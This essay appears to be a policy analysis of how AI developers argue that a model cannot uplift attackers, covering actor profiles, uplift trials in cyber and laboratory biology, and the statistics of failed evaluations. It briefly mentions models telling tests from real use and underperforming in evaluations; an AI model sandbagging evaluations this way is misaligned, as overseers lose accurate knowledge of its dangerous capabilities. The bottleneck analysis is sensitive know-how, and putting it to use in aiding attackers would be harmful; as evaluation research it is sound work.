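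The way researchers shorten their lists can make this worse. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of actor, target and type of attack in their example, and the SaferAI cyber models cover nine scenarios. One reason the researchers excluded scenarios was that they expected AI to add little to them. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise favoured attacks that AI seemed likely to help with. That makes sense for a study of where AI helps most, but a developer who does the same in an inability argument assumes part of the conclusion. The developer needs evidence that the model can't help with a route before leaving it out for that reason.

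To look for unlisted routes, a developer could ask two teams to list routes separately. Suppose one team finds 20 routes and the other finds 15, with 12 in common, so that they have found 23 between them. The capture-recapture formula, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a total of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, so about two routes are still missing. But the formula assumes that the teams search independently. If both learned from the same incident reports, they will tend to overlook the same routes, and the true number missing will probably be higher.

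The developer could also delete a known route from the list and see whether reviewers notice. Murray and colleagues did something similar with probabilities when they falsified three of the 12 estimates they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and a reviewer who notices that a familiar route is missing might not think of an unfamiliar one.

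A third option is to let people attempt a large part of the attack in a safe simulation, with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a threat simulation assessment and notes that it does not rely on assumptions about which capabilities are bottlenecks. If a participant succeeds by an unlisted route, the list is incomplete, but if nobody does, that is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a few participants in one simulation will try only a few routes.

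Showing which steps are bottlenecks and that none is left out is harder in biology and chemistry, which Jackson and colleagues say have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that studies of AI assistance with weapons might break national security laws or international treaties, and that researchers sometimes withhold results because they are sensitive. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check a developer's list of steps.

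Some steps matter only to certain actors. A criminal who demands a ransom has to collect the money without being traced, while a spy does not. An employee may already have the access that an outsider needs. A list of steps based on one typical attack will miss such differences, so the developer should write a separate list for each actor profile and have it checked by people who have investigated attackers of that type. Records of failed attempts would be especially useful because they show where people got stuck. But people who gave up early may have left no record, in which case investigators can't say what stopped them.

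The most capable attackers also keep their methods secret. Murray and colleagues leave "initial access" as one broad tactic for these attackers, because the methods are often unknown or highly varied. Officials with security clearances could compare a developer's list with secret intelligence and say whether the list omits anything important, without revealing what. But everyone else would have to trust them, and the officials themselves would know only about methods that their own side uses or has detected.

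The hardest omission to rule out is a route that exists only because of the model. The Google experts estimated what each phase would cost without AI, so the bottlenecks they found are those of attacks carried out without AI. Suppose an attacker has the resources to attack only ten targets, and so has to study each one carefully. A model that reduces the work each attempt takes might let the same attacker try 1,000 targets with hardly any preparation. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% with ten targets and 99% with 1,000. A test might correctly show that the model is useless at careful reconnaissance, but the attacker would no longer need that reconnaissance.

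Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled up existing kinds of attack. This is only slightly reassuring, because the attacker in the example gets around the bottleneck by scaling up, and the finding predates the first model to complete The Last Ones.

Developers can look for new routes before release by asking experts to re-estimate what the attack would require with the model available. They can also give skilled testers the model and a goal, and let them choose the method. Neither exercise can show that nobody will find a new route later. Jackson and colleagues point out that most risk models describe a single point in time, although attackers and defenders keep changing their tactics, and workshop participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep risk models up to date.

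A developer can reasonably claim that a list is complete as of a certain date and name the discoveries that would require revisiting that claim. Goemans and colleagues handle novel attacks in a similar way. This approach works only if the developer can still withdraw the model when a newly discovered route shows that the safety case was wrong, and it can't do that once the weights are public.

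## Describing the actors and what each one lacks

For real attackers, a developer has to work out from evidence which steps they cannot do, rather than starting from a given list as with Actors X, Y and Z. The developer also has to write up these gaps in an actor profile for each type of attacker. A useful profile has enough detail for a tester to recreate the attacker's situation. The invented profile below describes a version of Actor X who wants to break into a company's network.

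| Part of the profile | Entry for Actor X |
|---|---|
| Skills | Five years as a network administrator; has never found a new software flaw |
| Money | $10,000 |
| Time | Evenings and weekends for six months |
| Equipment | A good laptop and some rented servers |
| Helpers | None |
| Persistence | Will retry a failed step many times, but stops if an attempt attracts attention |
| Other AI tools | Any model whose weights are public |
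| Steps X cannot do unaided | Step C, finding a flaw to exploit (5% chance of success) |

The last row fills X's column in the step-by-actor table. The other rows explain why X cannot do C, and the tester uses them to decide how much help to simulate. For example, at roughly $85 for each 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6, $1,000 buys 11 runs and $10,000 buys 117. If a model has a 5% chance of doing C in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is 43% with the smaller budget and 99.8% with the larger one. With a threshold of 50%, the model supplies C only to the attacker with the larger budget. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that failed attempts do no damage, so the profile also needs entries for skill and persistence.

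Skill affects how much help an actor can get from a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes would-be attackers by six attributes. Its scale of technical sophistication ranges from people who can only type prompts, through people who run a model on their own machines, to people who alter its weights. Goemans and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could get more from a model by building an agent around it than by chatting with it. A state might also train the model on a private collection of software flaws that no tester has. If testers use the same chat window to represent every actor, they will underestimate how much the model can help the most skilled.

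An actor can close gaps without AI by getting help from others, as X and Y would if they cooperated. A team lacks only the steps that every member lacks. X and Z both lack C, so they would still lack it if they worked together.

The entry for other AI tools defines what "unaided" means. Murray and colleagues assumed a baseline in which attackers got no significant benefit from AI, using figures mostly from before attackers widely used it. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Comparing a model with a fixed baseline includes everything AI has added since, but no attacker today is limited to that baseline.

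The alternative baseline assumes that the actor can use every other model on the market. This can bring an actor closer to finishing, as when another company's model supplies D to Y. But it can also make an inability claim easier to defend. If another company's model already supplies C to X, every later developer can truthfully say that its own model supplies nothing X lacks, though this stops being true if the other company withdraws its model. Developers should therefore report results against both baselines.

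### Two published scales

Published scales usually rank attackers by overall capability. RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of cyber operation in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Murray and colleagues built their actor types from these levels, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions. Anterola and colleagues adapted the scale into five attacker tiers. They warn that their tiers are not equivalent to RAND's levels, because RAND describes operations to steal models from AI companies, while the tiers describe attackers who use AI against other victims.

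| Level | RAND: people, time and budget for one operation | Anterola and colleagues: typical attacks | Attempts a year without AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Password phishing, off-the-shelf malware | 100 million |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | 2.5 million |
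| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 75,000 |
| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Attacks on well-defended organisations through unknown flaws or suppliers | 3,200 |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | Disruption of critical infrastructure, national-scale compromise | 72 |

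RAND's definitions cover people, time, money, infrastructure and prior access, which make up a large part of an actor's profile. But RAND deliberately reduced these to one scale, on which each level includes every capacity of the levels below. X ranks above Z on such a scale because Z lacks everything X lacks and more, but X and Y can't be ranked because each can do something the other can't.

RAND's third level, for example, includes both criminal syndicates, which have skill but no access to the target, and disgruntled employees, who have access but much less skill and money. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. An AI model that is good at writing malicious code might help the syndicate little but the employee a great deal.

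RAND also produced something close to a step-by-actor table by asking experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible 38 attack methods are for each level. However, each score represents whichever actor in the level is best at that method. Suppose a syndicate scores 5 at exploiting software and 1 at using inside access, and an employee scores the reverse. The level would score 5 on both, although neither actor can do both. Scoring this way is a sensible precaution for a defender, who has to stop everyone in the level, but it is a mistake in an inability argument because it hides the employee's missing skill.

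Anterola and colleagues define their tiers mainly by example, without listing the skills, money or time that each involves. The odds they give for getting through each phase of an attack describe the attack more than the attacker. For instance, the odds of getting into the target are 70% for email fraud in the second tier and 10% for a strategic attack in the fifth. The second figure is lower because states choose harder targets, not because they are worse than fraudsters at breaking in, so readers can't tell from these odds which steps a state is unable to carry out.

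Anterola and colleagues also list four types of biological actor: a novice with basic scientific training, a semi-skilled person with a master's degree, an expert team with a laboratory, and a state programme. The expert team combines skill with equipment. The list includes neither an expert without a laboratory nor a well-equipped group without an expert, though a model might help the group far more than the expert.

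### Finding out what an actor lacks

The most direct way to find out what an actor lacks is to recruit similar people and see which steps they can do without the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with such experiments, in which participants rely only on internet search. They concede that volunteers' motives and practical constraints may differ from those of real attackers.

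Differences between test volunteers and real attackers can bias the result in either direction. A volunteer may give up after an afternoon on a problem that an attacker would work on for months, so the test makes attackers look less capable than they are. But a volunteer also has a quiet room, working equipment and no fear of arrest, and may therefore complete a step that an attacker would fail.

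Average success rates can also hide what each type of actor lacks. Suppose ten volunteers attempt steps A and B, and five can do only A while the other five can do only B. The group's success rate is 50% on each step, which is also what one type of person who is mediocre at both might score. But a model that is good at either step would give half of the volunteers the only step they lack. Testers should therefore record which steps each person can do, and write separate profiles for people with different gaps.

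Baselines are especially hard to set in biology. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported experts' concerns about uncertain data, conditions that vary from place to place, and the tacit knowledge that laboratory work depends on. People often cannot put tacit knowledge into words, so a questionnaire will not reveal who has it.

Case histories avoid the problem of motive, because the people in them were attackers. But they record what an attacker did, and are much weaker evidence of what the attacker could not do. A burglar who climbs through an open window may also be able to pick locks. RAND says that detected cases also understate the most advanced attackers, whose operations often run for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.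 In biology, Anterola and colleagues put the number of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so there are hardly any cases to study.

That leaves expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about the three lower levels than about the top two. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about a single ransomware scenario and found that their confidence in their own estimates varied greatly. The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step succeeds. This is mildly encouraging, because a step-by-actor table mostly uses estimates of that chance. Cybersecurity experts can also use records of real attacks to correct bad estimates, but a biologist has no such records when estimating how a novice would do at a stage that no novice has attempted.

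Some cells will remain doubtful, and which mistakes are dangerous depends on the claim. For the missing-step claim, it is dangerous to write "can do" when the actor lacks the step, because then nobody tests whether the model can supply it. Writing "lacks" when the actor can do the step only adds an unnecessary test.

The opposite is true of the gap-closing claim. If a developer believes that Y lacks B and D, a model that can supply only B seems safe. But if Y can already do D, that model gives Y the only step it was missing. The simplest remedy is to give Y two columns, one with the doubtful gap and one without, and require the claim to hold for both.

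### Why testing the easiest case is not enough

The rule from Goemans and colleagues is to test at least the "easiest" risk models and infer the results for the rest, which is an attractive shortcut when there are so many profiles to consider.

"Easiest" can mean the simplest attack by the least skilled person, as in the paper's worked example of a technical non-expert, or it can mean the case where the model has least to add. Suppose the threshold for supplying a step is again 50%. With the model's help, X's chance at step C rises from 5% to 60%, because X understands the advice and notices when it is wrong. X's chance of finishing is then also 60%. Z, who lacks four steps, goes from 1% to 10% at each, so by this standard the model supplies none of them. If the steps are independent and Z is certain to manage the rest, Z's chance of finishing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. A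 trial that recruited only novices would almost certainly record no successes.

CSIS makes the same point by adding a gate to its ladder of resources and expertise. The gate marks where a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. A small gain in resources or expertise may make the harm feasible for an expert but leave a novice far short of it. For example, CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants, but this would not give an ordinary person a weapons programme.

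An actor must complete every required step to succeed. One that can complete nine of ten steps is therefore no closer to success than one that can complete five, if neither can obtain what it lacks.

The rule also assumes that a model that cannot help with simple attacks will not help with sophisticated ones. Murray and colleagues' nine cyber models do not support this, as they show no consistent pattern of AI helping low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. This evidence is weak because most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts.

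A better shortcut for the missing-step claim is to imagine, for each step, an actor who can do everything else. The developer then tests whether the model can supply that step. If the model cannot help this actor, it probably cannot supply the step to anyone less capable. For a table of 14 tactics and five actors, this leaves 14 cells to test instead of 70. The drawback is that the model may fail the test only because it can help a kind of actor who does not exist.

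Supporters of the easiest-case rule can reply that few people have only one gap, and that those who do can buy or hire what they lack. Estimates from Anterola and colleagues give this some support. They estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks, nearly three-quarters of it from the two lowest tiers. The top two tiers add only $0.25 billion because Anterola and colleagues assumed that the model would give them little help. In the baseline without AI, the top two tiers make about three in every 100,000 attempts and cause 18% of the harm. These numbers are also illustrative, since the calculation divides a starting total of $500 billion among the tiers.

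A small number of attackers is therefore more reassuring when the risk is ordinary fraud than when it is a rare disaster. The tiers are also a poor guide to how many people lack only one thing they need, because such people could be in any tier.

If X can pay somebody to do C, then X does not lack C, and the profile should say so. Criminals do buy some steps, and one SaferAI scenario begins with buying stolen credentials. For rarer skills, X may not know whom to ask, and a specialist might cheat X, refuse, or go to the police. A model without safeguards, running on X's own computer, would remove most of these risks. A developer who leaves X out because X could hire help needs evidence that X could find someone willing to do the work.

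### Which actors count as plausible

The missing-step claim covers "any plausible actor", so its scope depends on which actors count as plausible. Murray and colleagues shortened their list partly by removing combinations of actor and target that they considered unrealistic. They gave the example of amateur hackers, who are generally unable to attack critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues, however, used almost the same combination for their worked example.

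The first choice is reasonable for modelling current attacks but would be a bad one in an inability argument. The amateur is unrealistic only because of the steps that amateurs lack, and the argument has to establish whether the model supplies those steps. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker has the model when they judge whether that attacker is realistic.

Another possible test is how many such people there are and how many of them want to do harm. Suppose 20,000 people in the world can do every step of a mass-casualty attack except one, and that each year one in 100,000 of them would try. That is one attempt every five years on average. The target in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a yearly probability below one in ten million. To meet it, the chance of each attempt succeeding with the model's help would have to be below about one in two million. Rarity alone could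 justify leaving these people out only if fewer than one in 200 billion of them tried each year. The plausibility cut-off should therefore depend on how bad the outcome would be, and should be much lower for mass casualties than for stolen credit cards.

Lack of access to the model is not a good reason to exclude a type of actor. Anterola and colleagues assume that a scheme restricted to vetted users would admit about 1% of the lowest tier of actors and nearly all of the highest. A developer that leaves out amateurs because they would fail an identity check is relying on a safeguard, which makes its argument a control argument rather than an inability argument.

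Excluding actors can also make a claim true by definition. A model that can supply only C makes the gap-closing claim false, because X needs only C. If the developer declares X implausible, the claim becomes true without any change to the model. If the developer also excludes Z, the missing-step claim becomes true too, because Y can already do C. If no actors remain, both claims are true of every model, including dangerous ones.

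If a safety case overlooks a type of actor, the cause is likely to be a definition. A developer might write that the model gives no significant help to "novices" and never consider a competent professional who lacks only one thing. Company thresholds often name a specific actor. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds". A reader can easily mistake a finding about those people for a finding about everyone.

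Developers have a commercial reason to keep the list of actors narrow. Goemans and colleagues raise the concern that evaluators might choose test tasks because the system does badly on them, and this concern applies equally to the choice of actors. The outside validation they recommend would help. CSIS proposes involving the government more directly by having CAISI work with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts to develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

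Whoever draws up the list of actor profiles should finalize it before testing begins, and record each profile they rejected and why. Reviewers can then add the rejected profiles back one at a time. If the inability claim fails for one of them, the safety case depends on excluding that profile, and the developer needs evidence that such an actor is too unlikely to matter.

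## Testing whether the model can supply one step to one actor

Actor X, the network administrator, lacks only step C, finding a flaw to exploit. Without the model, X has a 5% chance of finding one. To fill in this cell of the step-by-actor table, the developer must show that the model cannot raise that chance above the threshold, which is again 50%.

Suppose a tester asks the model to find a flaw in a practice system, and it fails. That failure is good evidence about X only if all of these are true:

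- The test is no harder for the model than the real step.
- The threshold is low enough that falling short of it is safe.
- The testers got at least as much out of the model as X could.
- The comparison takes account of X's other tools.
- The result will hold for as long as X can use the model.

### When a failed test counts

The practice system is a proxy task. Goemans and colleagues want developers to support the choice of proxy with expert opinion or with experiments on people. A proxy that is harder than the real task can lead to a false inability claim, because a model can fail it and still be useful to X. A proxy that is too easy is a minor problem for an inability argument, since a model that fails it will probably fail the real task too.

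A test can be too hard for reasons unrelated to the step. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for routine DNA work, allows the model one reply to a fixed request, although scientists usually go back and forth with a model and revise the plan. Its simulator also reports only the first error that blocks a plan, so evaluators can't tell whether the rest of the plan would have worked. Evaluators can check for this kind of problem by giving the proxy task to people who can do the real step. If those people fail it too, a model's failure is little evidence that it can't supply the step.

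The threshold is a judgement about harm that no test can provide. Because X lacks only C, X's chance of finishing equals X's chance of completing C. A model that raised that chance from 5% to 40% would make X eight times as likely to succeed, yet would not count as supplying the step. Translating a test score into a change in risk is even harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt, based on a laboratory trial with novices. Forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. On that estimate, risk grows much more slowly than uplift in the trial, but few people would accept a doubled risk of an epidemic.

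Elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do, has to match the actor's resources. X can pay for 117 long runs and connect the model to ordinary hacking tools, so a tester who makes ten attempts in a chat window has not tested what X could do with it. A model may also underperform in tests, even with its safeguards off. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In biology, an AI agent working with specialised biological software may have capabilities that testers would miss if they examined each separately, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

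X's profile allows any model with public weights, so a trial needs two comparison groups, one with only a search engine and one that also has such a model.

Results also go out of date. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that four new frontier models appeared during one eight-week trial, and that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a model most useful. It proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. Some models would then be in use for months before anyone had tested them properly. METR considers this tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which rules out models whose weights are public.

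### Automated tests, expert probing and trials with people

A developer can have the model attempt the step alone, have specialists question the model, or give the model to people who resemble the actor and see how well they carry out the step.

Automated tests are the cheapest kind, and the only kind a developer can easily repeat hundreds of times. They tend to underestimate the model when a person would have helped it fix an error. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly. All three real runs worked, which was better than the model did in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model did not always check its own work in simulation. In the real runs, they showed it each error message until the instructions ran. It usually needed only one correction, and any user could have pasted in the message.

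Automated tests can also overstate how much a model would help, because their materials are often tidier than real ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, on the grounds that tests built from charts in scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday work. A model that does well on polished charts may be much less help to someone trying to interpret unclear results in a lab.

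In biology, many automated tests can no longer support an inability claim. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains have come mostly on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Developers could once point out that their models scored below experts, but METR says that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score does not prove that a model can help an actor complete a step, but a developer whose model scores that high needs other evidence that it can't.

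Expert probing is more flexible because a specialist can follow up a vague answer, try another approach, and find kinds of help that nobody had thought to test. But specialists ask good questions and discard bad answers almost without noticing, and a novice may be unable to use or check an answer that a specialist could use at once. Expert probing therefore tends to overestimate how much a model helps novices. It may underestimate how much the model helps a skilled attacker, who has months to spend with it, whereas the specialist had a few afternoons. A specialist who only reads the advice can also be wrong about whether it would work.

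A controlled trial measures uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing how many succeed. As in experiments on what actors lack, the volunteers' motives and working conditions can bias the result in either direction. Volunteers may also use the model poorly, which makes it look less helpful than it would be to a practised attacker. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that these trials have virtually no established standards and that researchers define uplift in different ways, so a "twofold uplift" in one trial may not be comparable with one in another.

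Trials with experts are the hardest to run. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Developers are therefore likely to have the weakest evidence about skilled actors, who can make the best use of a model's answers.

### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose the model tries step C ten times and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be well above zero.

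If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten failures the bound is about 26%, so ten failures cannot rule out success rates below about 26% with 95% confidence. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n.

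An attacker can also try more than once. The last two columns of the table show the chance of at least one success in 11 runs and in 117 runs, if the model's true success rate is at the upper bound.

| Result of the test | Upper bound on success rate per run | Chance of a success in 11 runs | Chance of a success in 117 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% | 96% | over 99% |
| 0 of 59 | 5% | 43% | over 99% |
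| 0 of 299 | 1% | 10% | 69% |
| 0 of 506 | 0.6% | 6% | 50% |

With a threshold of 50%, 59 straight failures are enough for the attacker with 11 runs. For X, who can afford 117 runs, 299 failures are too few, and the developer needs 506. At this threshold, testers need about 4.3 times as many failed runs as the actor can afford. At $85 a run, 506 runs would cost about $43,000, a small sum for a developer of frontier models.

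These bounds assume that every run is an independent sample of the real step. Suppose the testers instead run ten exercises 30 times each, and the model either always solves a given exercise or never does. The 300 failures then amount to only ten independent samples, and the bound is 26% again. The bounds also don't account for better elicitation. If the testers' instructions were poor, the model could fail 506 times and still succeed with better ones.

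Few trials with people come near these numbers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists two small laboratory trials from 2025, one with eight participants and one with ten, five in each group. If all five people with the model in the second trial had failed, their true success rate could still have been as high as 45%.

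### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

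The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that represent stages in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task and as many attempts as they liked, but no teacher or written procedure. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered their main comparison before the trial began.

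The main comparison was how many participants completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four participants with models completed them, as did five participants without models.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
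| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% against 63%, a difference that is significant taken alone. But Hong and colleagues made several comparisons and did not adjust for that.

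They also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It estimates that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which spans a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect. This is a fair reading for novices with those AI models if "large" means multiplying the chance of success by more than about two and a half.

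### Why the result leaves individual tasks open

The trial's result of 5.2% against 6.6% doesn't rule out that the models helped with some of the tasks.

One reason is that the trial had little power to detect an effect on the full set. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and far fewer people did. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

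Completing the full set also depends mostly on the hardest tasks. Suppose novices have a 55%, 18% and 12% chance of completing three independent tasks, roughly the rates of the internet group. About 1.2% would complete all three. A model that guaranteed success at the first task but didn't help with the others would raise this to 2.2%. A trial of 153 people could not detect that difference, even though the model would have supplied the first step to everyone who lacked it.

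More detailed records do suggest that the models helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and more people in the AI group reached each stage, except the last stage of cloning. In cell culture, the median time to success was 31 days with models and 45 without. People with models also asked for cloning materials sooner, though they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

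Whether the trial supports a missing-step claim depends on the success rate below which novices count as lacking a step. If that threshold is 50%, novices do not lack cell culture, because 55% of them managed it without AI. They do lack cloning, virus production and RNA quantification, and the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not supply these steps. No more than 18% of the AI group succeeded at any one of them, and the 95% confidence intervals are all below 30%. If the threshold is 15%, the trial does not settle whether AI supplied virus production. The observed success rate was 12% without AI and 18% with it, but the trial is too small to show whether that difference was due to chance.

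The participants' situation also differed from an attacker's, making the work harder in some ways and easier in others. The trial allowed 156 hours of laboratory time, about four weeks of full-time work, and participants could not study between sessions. Someone with a year might get much further. But the researchers also provided the laboratory and supplies, simplified the cloning, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A novice attacker would have to handle all of this.

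Participants may also have got less from the models than a practised user would. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. However, the people who used the models most were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They found no sign that prior biology experience changed the models' effect, but everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so this is almost no evidence about trained biologists.

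### Newer models and newer trials

The participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the second half of the trial. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the trial cannot show what current models would do. The researchers kept the conversations and laboratory notebooks, however, and these contain some clues.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined those records to find where people in the AI group had failed at cloning. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and did the analysis with RAND. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and decide how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Since only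 12 succeeded, the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

But according to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several extra pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plans could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

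If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and they had then done as well as those 29, about 25 people would have succeeded at cloning, or 32% of the AI group, twice the actual rate. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the models' wrong advice clearly reduced some participants' chance of success, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which would help novices in particular.

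"Molecular cloning" is therefore too broad for a single row of the table, because it combines a planning step with a manual one. Someone with good laboratory skills who lacked only the plan would have got poor advice from these models in 2025, but would probably get much better advice now.

More recent trials have mostly tested work on computers or on paper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists the study as having 57 novices and a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which are of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Models of similar ability therefore had a large effect on computer-based tasks and at most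 a modest one on laboratory work. The study by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant than the laboratory trial for an actor who lacks only a computer-based step.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a 20-person planning trial that compared Beam, a model with public weights, with Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work and found no significant difference. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives material uplift, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. In a trial with ten people in each group, if one person succeeds in the first group, six must succeed in the second before the difference is statistically significant. Even a perfect tie would show only that Beam helps no more than Kimi K3, not that both models help no more than a search engine.

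The shortage of large laboratory trials has more to do with skilled staff, which METR regards as the scarcer resource, than with cost. According to METR, the trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology test questions, but took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Most of the cost is fixed, so a trial could add a second or third model fairly cheaply.

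### The dispute over hands-on skill

Developers and biologists often argue that a chatbot cannot teach laboratory work because much of it is tacit knowledge that people learn only by doing. If they are right, novices will remain unable to perform the steps that depend on this knowledge, however good the models become.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. They use the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that language models can describe those things in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded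 that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

This is expert probing, which has the usual weakness that nobody followed the model's advice. The trial by Hong and colleagues gave newer models to real novices, who were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people with only the internet. That is strong evidence against the conclusion about 2024 models, at least for beginners with a few weeks to work, but weaker evidence against a claim about someone who would keep trying for years.

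The trial gives more support to the broader argument about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group learned it without a mentor. So people can learn some supposedly tacit skills from text and video, although in this trial they learned them mostly from the internet, and AI added at most a little.

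"Tacit knowledge" also covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio essay, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that running a whole procedure correctly takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial supports their estimate for cell culture. It gives less support to the idea that the remaining work is easy, since over 80% of each group failed at cloning and at virus production, even with unlimited attempts.

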